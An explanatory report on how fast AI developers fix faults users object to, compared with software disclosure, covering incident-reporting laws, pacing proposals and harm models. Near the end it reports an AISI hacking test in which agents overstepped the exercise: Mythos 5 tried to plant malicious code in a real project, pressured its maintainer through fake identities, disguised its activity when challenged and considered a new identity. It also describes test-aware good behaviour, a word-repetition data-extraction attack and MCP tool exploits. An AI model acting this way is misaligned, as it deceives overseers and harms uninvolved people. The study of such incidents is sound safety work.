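The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days for a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixes.

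Lbath and colleagues conclude that vendors have kept meeting the deadline. That is generous, because in a year with a median of 119 days, close to half of the fixes may have come after day 120. The figures also leave out the worst cases, which are the flaws that vendors did not fix.

Google fixes flaws in its Chrome browser much faster. The median time for flaws reported by outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system with finding the flaw took 16 to 26 days.

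Whether a vendor fixes a flaw seems to depend partly on how many reports arrive at once. Project Zero, a Google team that selects its findings carefully, reported 376 flaws from 2019 to 2021, and vendors had fixed 93% of them by early 2022. Anthropic sent 3,216 flaws found with AI straight to the people who maintain the software, who had fixed 5% of them by November 2026. When an outside firm reviewed the reports first, maintainers fixed 25%. Lbath and colleagues warn that these programs differ in other ways, such as the severity of the flaws. The maintainers had also probably had less time to deal with Anthropic's reports. Still, the result suggests that collecting thousands of complaints from social media may not speed up corrections.

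### Flaws in the tools that agents use

Many AI agents use outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. These programs, called MCP servers, offer tools for tasks such as fetching a web page or searching a database. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, studied 53 security flaws in 45 of these servers. They measured delays from the earliest public report, so their figures are easy to compare with delays measured from a first objection.

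Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw. The flaws still open when data collection ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that 41 flaws were fixed and 12 were still open. Including the time those 12 had already been public raises the average for all 53 to about 50 days, and the true average must be higher because they were still unfixed.

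Four of the 41 repaired flaws, or 9.8%, were still exploitable after the fix. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into plain text, had a flaw that let an attacker trick an agent into fetching private pages from the server's own network. The maintainer added a check that rejected private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could get around it. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes were incomplete. As with changes to model behavior, a first fix to software may not last, but an outsider can often prove that a software fix failed by running the attack again.

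Shi and colleagues also tested a quicker remedy that does not change the faulty code. They added a warning to each tool's description and had the model reconsider every call before making it. In tests with GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 56.6% to 0.04%.

This looks like an excellent stopgap, but the reported results count only successful attacks, not how many legitimate requests the model would also refuse. One result suggests it might refuse quite a few. Without the second look, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw cut successful attacks to 9.9%, while a correct but general warning cut them only to 21.6%. The model may have become more cautious about everything.

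### How far the comparison holds

Some AI developers have been quick compared with software vendors. OpenAI changed its flattering model in under four days. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, still less than every yearly median at the Zero Day Initiative. But both companies were undoing changes they had recently made. Repairs that needed a new model took much longer. Google took 188 days to let Gemini generate people again, and the three companies in the first face analysis study took between 66 and 190 days to release new versions. That study came closest to coordinated disclosure, since the companies had their results privately for 52 days before The New York Times named them.

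A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for everyone in a day, whereas a patch for ordinary software can take over six months to reach 90% of a large organization's machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't change the copies that other people run.

In other respects, a disputed behavior is harder to handle than a security flaw. A good security report includes an input that triggers the flaw, which the vendor can run again to test the repair. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary, so the developer may be unable to reproduce the one shown in a screenshot.

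A bigger problem is that people may disagree about what the correct behavior is. Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct if it removes the cause of the flaw without breaking the software. Hardly anyone wants to keep a flaw that lets strangers read private files, but no patch could have satisfied both the users who disliked GPT-4o's warmth and those who wanted it back. A 90-day limit on repairing "coldness" would be meaningless unless somebody first decided how warm a chatbot should be.

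Some complaints, however, concern behavior that few people would defend, such as undressing children in photographs or inventing a murder conviction for a real man. A deadline for fixing such faults makes as much sense as it does in software. It would still need a pass mark, such as no more than one failure in 1,000 attempts, because developers can rarely guarantee that a model with varied answers will never fail.

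Initial secrecy is also appropriate for only some chatbot faults. It is sensible to tell the developer first about a way to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot. But if a chatbot is telling users to stop taking their medication, those users need to know immediately, and keeping the problem secret for 90 days would protect only the company.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have used coordinated disclosure for a chatbot flaw. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually output text it had memorized in training, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on November 28.

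The researchers distinguished the exploit, an odd request, from the vulnerability, the model's memorization of private text. A developer can block the request with a filter, but the memorized text stays in place until the model is retrained. If a deadline counted the filter as a fix, a developer could meet it without removing the memorized text.

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a general system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It has three parts:

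- A standard form for flaw reports. It asks for details such as the version of the system, how to reproduce the behavior, and which of the developer's policies or documented expectations it violates.
- Disclosure programs at AI companies. These would accept many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and would promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith.
- A shared center that passes reports on. The same trick often works on several companies' models, so telling one developer may leave the others exposed.

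The question about policies avoids the need for an agreed correct version, because reviewers can hold a company to what it has already promised. OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy in its models, so a report about flattery in April 2025 would have had a clear basis. The weakness is that the company writes the standard. Meta's internal rules once allowed romantic conversations with children, so a reviewer who followed them would have rejected a parent's complaint about one.

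Protection for testers also matters, because many developers' terms could be read as forbidding benchmarking. But the proposal would help researchers more than ordinary users, who are unlikely to fill in a form about a chatbot's version after it insults them. The proposal also focuses mostly on getting reports to the right people. The developer would still have to act on them, and the main pressure to do so would be the prospect of publication.

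### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. These laws cover much graver harm than most of the faults users complain about, and their reporting deadlines generally run from when the company itself learns of an incident.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How soon | Must the system change? | On December 5, 2026 |
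|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | providers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | without undue delay | no fixed change; reports cover possible corrective measures | in force |
| EU code of practice | companies that signed it | same | 2 to 15 days | no, but the case stays open until the company takes corrective measures | in effect, voluntary |
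| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | national authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 to 15 days | yes, corrective action | formally in force, little practical effect yet |
| California SB 53 | developers of frontier models | state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | no | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | developers of frontier models | new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | no | starts January 1, 2027 |

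**The EU code of practice.** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed other parts of the act this year, left these duties alone, as National Law Review confirms. The act itself gives no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies them for the companies that sign it, counting from when the company learns that its model was involved:

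- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. If a teenager in Europe died in circumstances like Adam Raine's, and the developer first learned of it from a lawsuit, the developer would have ten days to report the death. OpenAI released its parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, so a regulator would have heard about the case more than three weeks before parents got the controls.

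The code also requires companies to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media posts and incident databases, which makes it harder for them to say they did not know about one. Each report has to give the start and end dates of the incident and what the company did about it, "if anything". Outsiders usually lack these dates, but the reports go to officials rather than the public.

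Companies must send an update on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code counts an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, but it sets no deadline for taking them, so a company could leave a fault in place for a year and still meet the reporting rules by filing about a dozen updates.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone died, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. They must investigate without delay and take corrective action. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. In an ordinary case, the authority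 should therefore act within 22 days of the company becoming aware of the incident, which would be much faster than the investigations into Grok.

A provider must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in ways that could hide the cause. That could delay a hasty fix by a few hours, but a company that keeps a copy of the faulty version should be able to roll back without trouble.

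Whether anyone has to comply today is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the reporting duty as in force since August 2, 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little effect while no system legally counts as one. The Commission also had to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but published a draft 55 days after that date, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

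California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and covers only "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. ChatGPT's flattery, Claude's misrouted requests and the photographs edited to undress people would not have come close to qualifying.

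New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written before lawmakers amended the act, counts California's 15 days from discovering an incident and New York's 72 hours from determining that one occurred. The difference may therefore be smaller than it looks, since a company that takes two weeks to determine that an incident occurred could report to both states at about the same time.

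Members of the public will also be able to report incidents in New York. According to IRMI, they must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. They can't sue under the act if no action follows a report, because only the state can enforce it.

Neither state's reporting rule requires a developer to change its model. A fast report could still lead to a faster correction, since an official who knows about a problem can question the developer about it, as Ofcom questioned X about its age checks. The companion-chatbot laws regulate behavior more directly but apply to a narrower set of products.

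**A duty to correct.** The EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of people without their consent, has applied since December 2, 2026, and goes further than any of these reporting rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it covers both systems designed to make such images and systems whose weak safeguards make them a foreseeable result. Providers of the second kind must have measures that reliably prevent the images and must "correct observed or reported misuse". If the ban had applied in May 2025, xAI could not simply have let its first fix lapse after people reported what Grok was doing.

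The duty to correct has no deadline, so regulators and courts will have to decide how long is too long. The ban on images of adults is also narrow, covering only realistic pictures of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry in January showed women in bikinis and would probably still be legal under this rule.

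## What a delay costs, and the argument over learning after release

A legal duty to correct a fault is hard to enforce if nobody has decided how long is too long. One way to approach the question is to estimate how much harm the fault does before the developer fixes it:

harm before correction = uses per day × chance of harm per use × severity × days of delay

Here are two hypothetical faults. One unit of severity is about as bad as wasting an hour on a plan that a chatbot should have criticized.

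| | Mild fault, very large scale | Rare, severe fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 500 million | 10 million |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| People harmed per day | 5 million | 1 |
| Severity | 1 | 100,000 |
| Days of delay | 4 | 365 |
| People harmed in total | 20 million | 365 |
| Total harm | 20 million units | 36.5 million units |

The severe fault does nearly twice as much harm, although it affects 365 people instead of 20 million. A developer who ranked faults by the number of complaints would put it last. But the result depends heavily on the severity, and the mild fault would be worse if the severe one did less than about 55,000 units of harm per victim.

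Fixing the mild fault two days sooner prevents 10 million units of harm, as much as fixing the severe fault 100 days sooner. If staff can work on only one of them this week, working on the mild one prevents more harm under this model. But a year-long delay is long enough that the developer could cut 100 days from it.

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, used similar quantities to judge how easily people can correct a technology. Croy (1996) writes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that he considered the cost of watching for mistakes, the cost of a mistake, and the time it takes to correct. Croy objects that nobody can estimate these costs when a technology is new. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The chance of harm per use is just as hard to know before people start using a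 chatbot, and afterwards the developer may be the only one who knows it.

### Where the multiplication fails

Under the model, harm stops when the fault is fixed. That is roughly true of bad advice on a business plan, but an altered photograph keeps circulating after the chatbot refuses to make another, and a death is permanent. The model also implies that enough wasted hours would be worse than a death, which many people would reject. A developer could handle irreversible harm separately by deciding in advance to restrict the feature after a single credible case, while staff investigate.

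*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between a disaster that society can recover from and the permanent loss of what people need for a viable future. In the second, most extreme case, a correction would come too late however quickly it followed.

Harm can also grow as it spreads. Suppose a fault does 100 units of harm in its first week and twice as much in each week that follows. The total is 1,500 units after four weeks and 25,500 after eight. Doubling the delay makes the harm 17 times as large, whereas in the simple model it would only double. For faults like this, acting in the first few days prevents much more harm than a thorough repair two months later.

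The multiplication also assumes that each use does harm separately. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways this assumption can fail for services such as electricity, transport and finance. Several services may rely on the same AI component and fail together, or the failure of one may bring down others that depend on it. They add that widespread failure would not by itself threaten humanity's survival.

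### When the next change arrives before the response

A delay costs more if the system changes again in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki call this problem "control lag". To avoid it, the time needed to assess a consequential change and respond adequately has to be shorter than the time until the next one:

response time < time between consequential changes

Suppose a company makes a significant change to its system every 60 days, but its staff handle one change at a time and need 90 days to assess and respond to each. In 360 days, the company will make six changes and the staff will finish responding to four. Some of their work will also concern a version that customers no longer use.

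Sienicki and Sienicki warn that breaking the condition does not by itself show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the new version, or the company may hold it back until a response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. It is worrying when a company repeatedly deploys consequential changes before anyone can assess or limit their effects. They do not measure how often that happens.

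The documented delays mostly understate the response time in this condition because they end at the first change, and an adequate response may take much longer.

The table counts the major models OpenAI and Anthropic released during delays of different lengths. It leaves out small models, models launched only for developers, and updates that kept an old name. Each period ends on October 29, 2025, the day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. That was 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death.

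| Length of delay | Releases | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0 | none |
| Three months | 3 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Twenty months | 11 | those three, Claude 3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, o3, Claude 4 |

A correction that takes a week is usually finished before the next major model appears, but not always. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 two days apart. If a correction took 20 months, someone who objected to a chatbot in early 2024 would be dealing with different products by the time it arrived. Releases have probably become more frequent since then. OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in the four and a half months after July 9, 2026.

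The count is only a rough guide to consequential changes. It leaves out the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because the model kept its name. It also includes releases that may have had no effect on a particular fault. For example, Anthropic's release of a new Claude did not change Character.AI's problem.

### How late feedback causes overcorrection

A developer can also make a fault worse by responding to outdated complaints. Collingridge, as Croy quotes him, imagined a controller whose adjustments to a system each take "time to become effective", and such a controller is likely to overcorrect.

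Suppose users want a chatbot with a warmth of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and version 1 scores 8. Their complaints arrive only after the developer has finished version 2, which also scores 8. Staff then lower the warmth by 3 points in version 3, to the 5 that users want. But when they plan version 4, the latest complaints they have are about version 2, so they take off another 3 points, which lowers the score to 2.

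| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth if staff correct the whole error | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Warmth if staff correct half the error | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.6 |

With full corrections, the chatbot's warmth swings between 8 and 2 forever, even though everyone wants the same thing and the staff do what complainants ask. Half-sized corrections take longer to remove the original fault but never cause a large error afterwards. If the complaints about version 3 had arrived in time, the staff would have left the warmth at 5.

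ChatGPT's tone swung similarly in 2025. The colder GPT-5 followed the flattering update, and in October Sam Altman announced a warmer version.

Late feedback may partly explain why users mocked the flattery in April and then missed GPT-4o in August, because a new model takes months to train and its developers have to choose its manner well before launch. But it can't explain everything, since OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within about a day of the protest. A simpler explanation is that the two complaints probably came mostly from different people. When users disagree, no level of warmth will end the complaints, and a company that follows the loudest users will keep changing direction even if it hears from them immediately. Making smaller changes would help whether the problem is late feedback or disagreement among users, as would asking a random sample of users who have not complained.

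### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that it should release models gradually and learn from what happens. The company set out the case in 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is generally smarter than people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a company can't plan everything in advance.
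2. Using less powerful systems in the real world shows what goes wrong, and leaves fewer situations in which the developer has only one chance to get it right.
3. A gradual transition gives the public and lawmakers time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules.
4. People can therefore decide what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

OpenAI called learning after release "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It also wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted.

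OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, connects the argument to how AI progresses. The company reasons that if AGI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could practice for it only by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

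OpenAI says that if risks become unacceptable, it may limit a model to trusted users, run it in a restricted setting, or release only the tools the model has produced. It also says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in this statement. He argues that the statement subtly favors release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI is a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence rests on unproven assumptions and that the company should be responsible for proving them.

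The flattering update supports OpenAI's case for learning after release quite well, because users quickly found a fault that the company's tests had missed. But developers don't automatically learn from a release. xAI had to restrict Grok twice, and Anthropic twice struggled to recognize similar complaints.

Part of the argument also depends on who is harmed while the company learns. An irritated ChatGPT user loses little and benefits from the repair a week later, but a teenager who comes to harm doesn't benefit from parental controls that arrive afterwards. In both cases the stakes were low for most users but not all, and a company can't always tell in advance which of the users it is experimenting on could be seriously harmed.

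### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* gave a more pessimistic account of learning from use. He argued that when a technology is new, people could easily change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

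Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could still have changed its design and use fairly easily, but they could not foresee lead in the air or dependence on oil. Decades later the problems were obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct later controls.

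Chatbots fit the dilemma only partly. A developer can change a chatbot overnight for hundreds of millions of people by editing its system prompt, which no carmaker could do with cars already on the road. But people and businesses adapt to a chatbot quickly. GPT-4o was 15 months old when OpenAI removed it for most users, and some of them had already organized their work or their emotional lives around it, so the difficulty of changing it was social and commercial rather than technical.

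Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. He advised people to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several options open. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which also include making a technology less sensitive to errors, preventing it from becoming entrenched, and choosing many small units over a few large ones. A chatbot with one default model for a billion users is nearly the opposite of many small units, but an AI developer could still apply some of the other advice by keeping an older model ready, releasing an update to 1% of users first, or discouraging hospitals from relying on a single model.

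Croy raises two objections to this advice. Flexibility costs money, and although mistakes are certain to happen, they may not be bad enough to justify the expense. People also usually know something about a new technology. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of a car in 1908. Croy therefore suggests pursuing several lines of development and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

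Croy's point about partial knowledge applies well to recent chatbots. OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy, and xAI knew about the misuse of Grok, while their systems were still easy to change, so ignorance explains less of these delays than the dilemma would suggest.

### Proposals to slow development

A developer can meet the response-time condition either by responding faster or by changing its systems less often. In 2026 many people inside the AI companies began to argue for a slower pace. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 of them asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary.

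In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that 11 weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

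In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that governments are slow and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

On November 30, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a general pacing of the most advanced models, and a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. As a first step, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

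The proposed wait limits a company's internal use of the model, and the proposal has no rule on sales to the public. If a company released the model during the wait, users would have 60 to 90 days to find its faults before the company could use it to help design a successor. In most of the best-documented complaints about ChatGPT and Claude, the developer made its first change in under five weeks, so the wait would be long enough for a change that quick, but not for a repair as slow as Google's to Gemini's images of people.

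A badly designed wait could also delay repairs. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a stricter version. A developer would send an auditor a short code identifying the model's exact weights, and for a fixed number of days could then use the model only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one model early, such as a corrected version needed to counter a harmful one. Amodei's wait needs such an exception less, because it covers only research on improving capabilities.

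### Objections to the waiting period

Many critics consider the wait far too short. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, ran the proposals through its computer model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
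|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous.

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay has even less effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so most of the six weeks was not lost.

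Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written of gaining "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock's estimate agrees with Lifland's figures but isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses use the same model of AI progress. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but it still seems right that a wait achieves little if the previous model is nearly as good.

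These forecasts measure how much a delay postpones powerful AI, but a delay can also give staff time to find faults. Fourteen days is not long for that, since Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm a single bug in Claude Code, even with customers already complaining about it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to driving near the edge of a canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

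Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small requires a slowdown of many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. Much of their disagreement depends on how long it will take to learn to control such systems, which nobody knows.

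Whether one company should stop training alone is a separate dispute. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that if the race will continue anyway, a careful company that stops unilaterally gives up a lead it could have used for safety research when it would help most. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop conditionally, moving its staff to safety and product work and resuming training if nobody followed. That answers part of Alexander's objection, but the company would still have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

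Other critics think the proposals go too far. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large developers can afford the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His argument is stronger against audits and embedded evaluators, which cost money, than against a wait that applies only to the most capable new models. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and alter them.

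Amodei wants to keep the existing ways of objecting alongside these rules. He says states should be free to go further in most areas, and a company that follows the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about the most advanced models and about liability, but sees room for federal law to override the states on matters such as deepfakes and child safety. The drawback is that states have so far been quicker than Congress to regulate how chatbots treat children.

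OpenAI has moved some way toward its critics. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, still calls it imperative to build smarter AI but also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In that statement, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their warning is hard to reconcile with relying on gradual release alone, because people can't correct a system whose faults they can't recognize.

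Developers also can't learn from the public's use of a model they haven't released. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If the companies keep such models internal, the public avoids some dangers but can't object to how the models behave, even if staff use them to build the next ones.

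## Agents that act before anyone can object

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent can send messages, change files or break into a computer before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone reads it, and that reader can reject it or post a screenshot.

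The people affected by an agent's actions may never have used the system. Many women whose photographs Grok altered had never used it either. Anybody could see those pictures, but an organization may not notice that an agent has broken into its computers. If the agent was working inside an AI company or in a laboratory test, the public usually finds out only when the company or the tester announces it.

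### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise, with 122 runs in total, in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 runs and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

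In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

- July 25: The unauthorized activity starts.
- July 28: AISI's security staff notice unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, AISI stops every run.
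- August 4: AISI publishes what happened, having first told GitHub, the website that hosts the software project.
- August 31: Anthropic responds in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- October 1: AISI announces in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has changed how it runs such tests.
- October 23: AISI publishes an analysis of the model's conduct, on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

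AISI took about three days to notice the activity and an hour to stop it. The public learned of it seven days later, so AISI had stopped the activity before most people could have objected. The practice changed 65 days after detection. Stopping the activity within about three days was fast by the standards of chatbots, but that is a long time for an agent to act unobserved.

One outsider publicly challenged the malicious code while the agent, Mythos 5, was still running. When people complain to a chatbot company, the company can use the complaint to correct the system. This objection reached the agent instead of AISI or Anthropic, and the agent responded by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. It also considered continuing under a new identity.

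AISI gives several reasons for the behavior. The exercise was hard, and mistakes in the setup sometimes led the agent to conclude it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. By October 1, it could resume most of its testing. It had also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behavior, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

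Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that some models need controlled access to realistic online environments, because testers who close off the internet can't see what those models would do in a real attack. He seems right, but testers have to control the access while the test is running.

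### Whether newer models attack less

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's October analysis, in which researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task. Everything the models reached was simulated, so no real person was at risk.

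| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. People who objected to an agent's conduct therefore can't assume that the next release will correct it.

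The improvement in Claude may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. A model may behave well only because it recognizes such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably acts as its developer intends.

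A second experiment supports their caution. The team restarted models from the point just before the attack in the original incident. They edited the summary of earlier work that an agent relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

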